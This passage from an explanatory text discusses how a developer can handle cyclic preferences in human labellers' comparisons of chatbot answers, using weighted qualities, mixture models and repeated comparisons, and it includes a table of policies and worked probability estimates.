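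To pick a winner, the developer has to weight the qualities. With equal weights, all three answers score 6. Doubling the weight on accuracy gives A 9 points, B 8 and C 7. Dropping the preference for C over A would give the same ranking, but with weights the developer has stated the reason for it and can change them for a user who asks for a short answer.

A mixture of the three rankings may still describe the labeller badly. If each ranking has a one-third share, the mixture predicts that the labeller will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, but this labeller always does.

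Asking the labeller to repeat the three comparisons helps separate slips from stable preferences. Suppose each choice has a 10% chance of error, independently of the others. A labeller who counts qualities will produce the same cycle again 73% of the time, compared with about 7% for a labeller who has a single ranking and produced the first cycle by mistake. The developer can also show all three answers together and ask which one to send. If the labeller picks A, the developer knows what the chatbot should do without having to treat any of the earlier verdicts as wrong.

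How well each policy works depends on where the cycle came from:

| Source of the cycle | Delete a verdict | Model several orderings | Ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking and a slip | Works if the developer drops the wrong verdict | Adds rankings that nobody holds | The cycle usually disappears |
| One person who counts qualities | Leaves a ranking by one quality | Understates how firm the choices are | The cycle usually returns |
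| Three people with different priorities | Leaves one person's ranking | Fits their choices | Each person is consistent |

Asking labellers to repeat their comparisons costs the most, but a developer could do it for a sample of cycles and use the results to choose a policy for the rest. Suppose the sample has 100 cycles, each from a single labeller. Some come from slips and the others from labellers choosing whichever response is better on more qualities, and each verdict has a 10% chance of error in both groups. If 40 cycles reappear in the second round, about half of the 100 came from counting qualities. Deleting a verdict from every cycle would then often replace a considered preference with a ranking that the labeller does not hold. The estimate would be too high if labellers remembered their first choices and repeated them, so the developer should leave some time between the two rounds.
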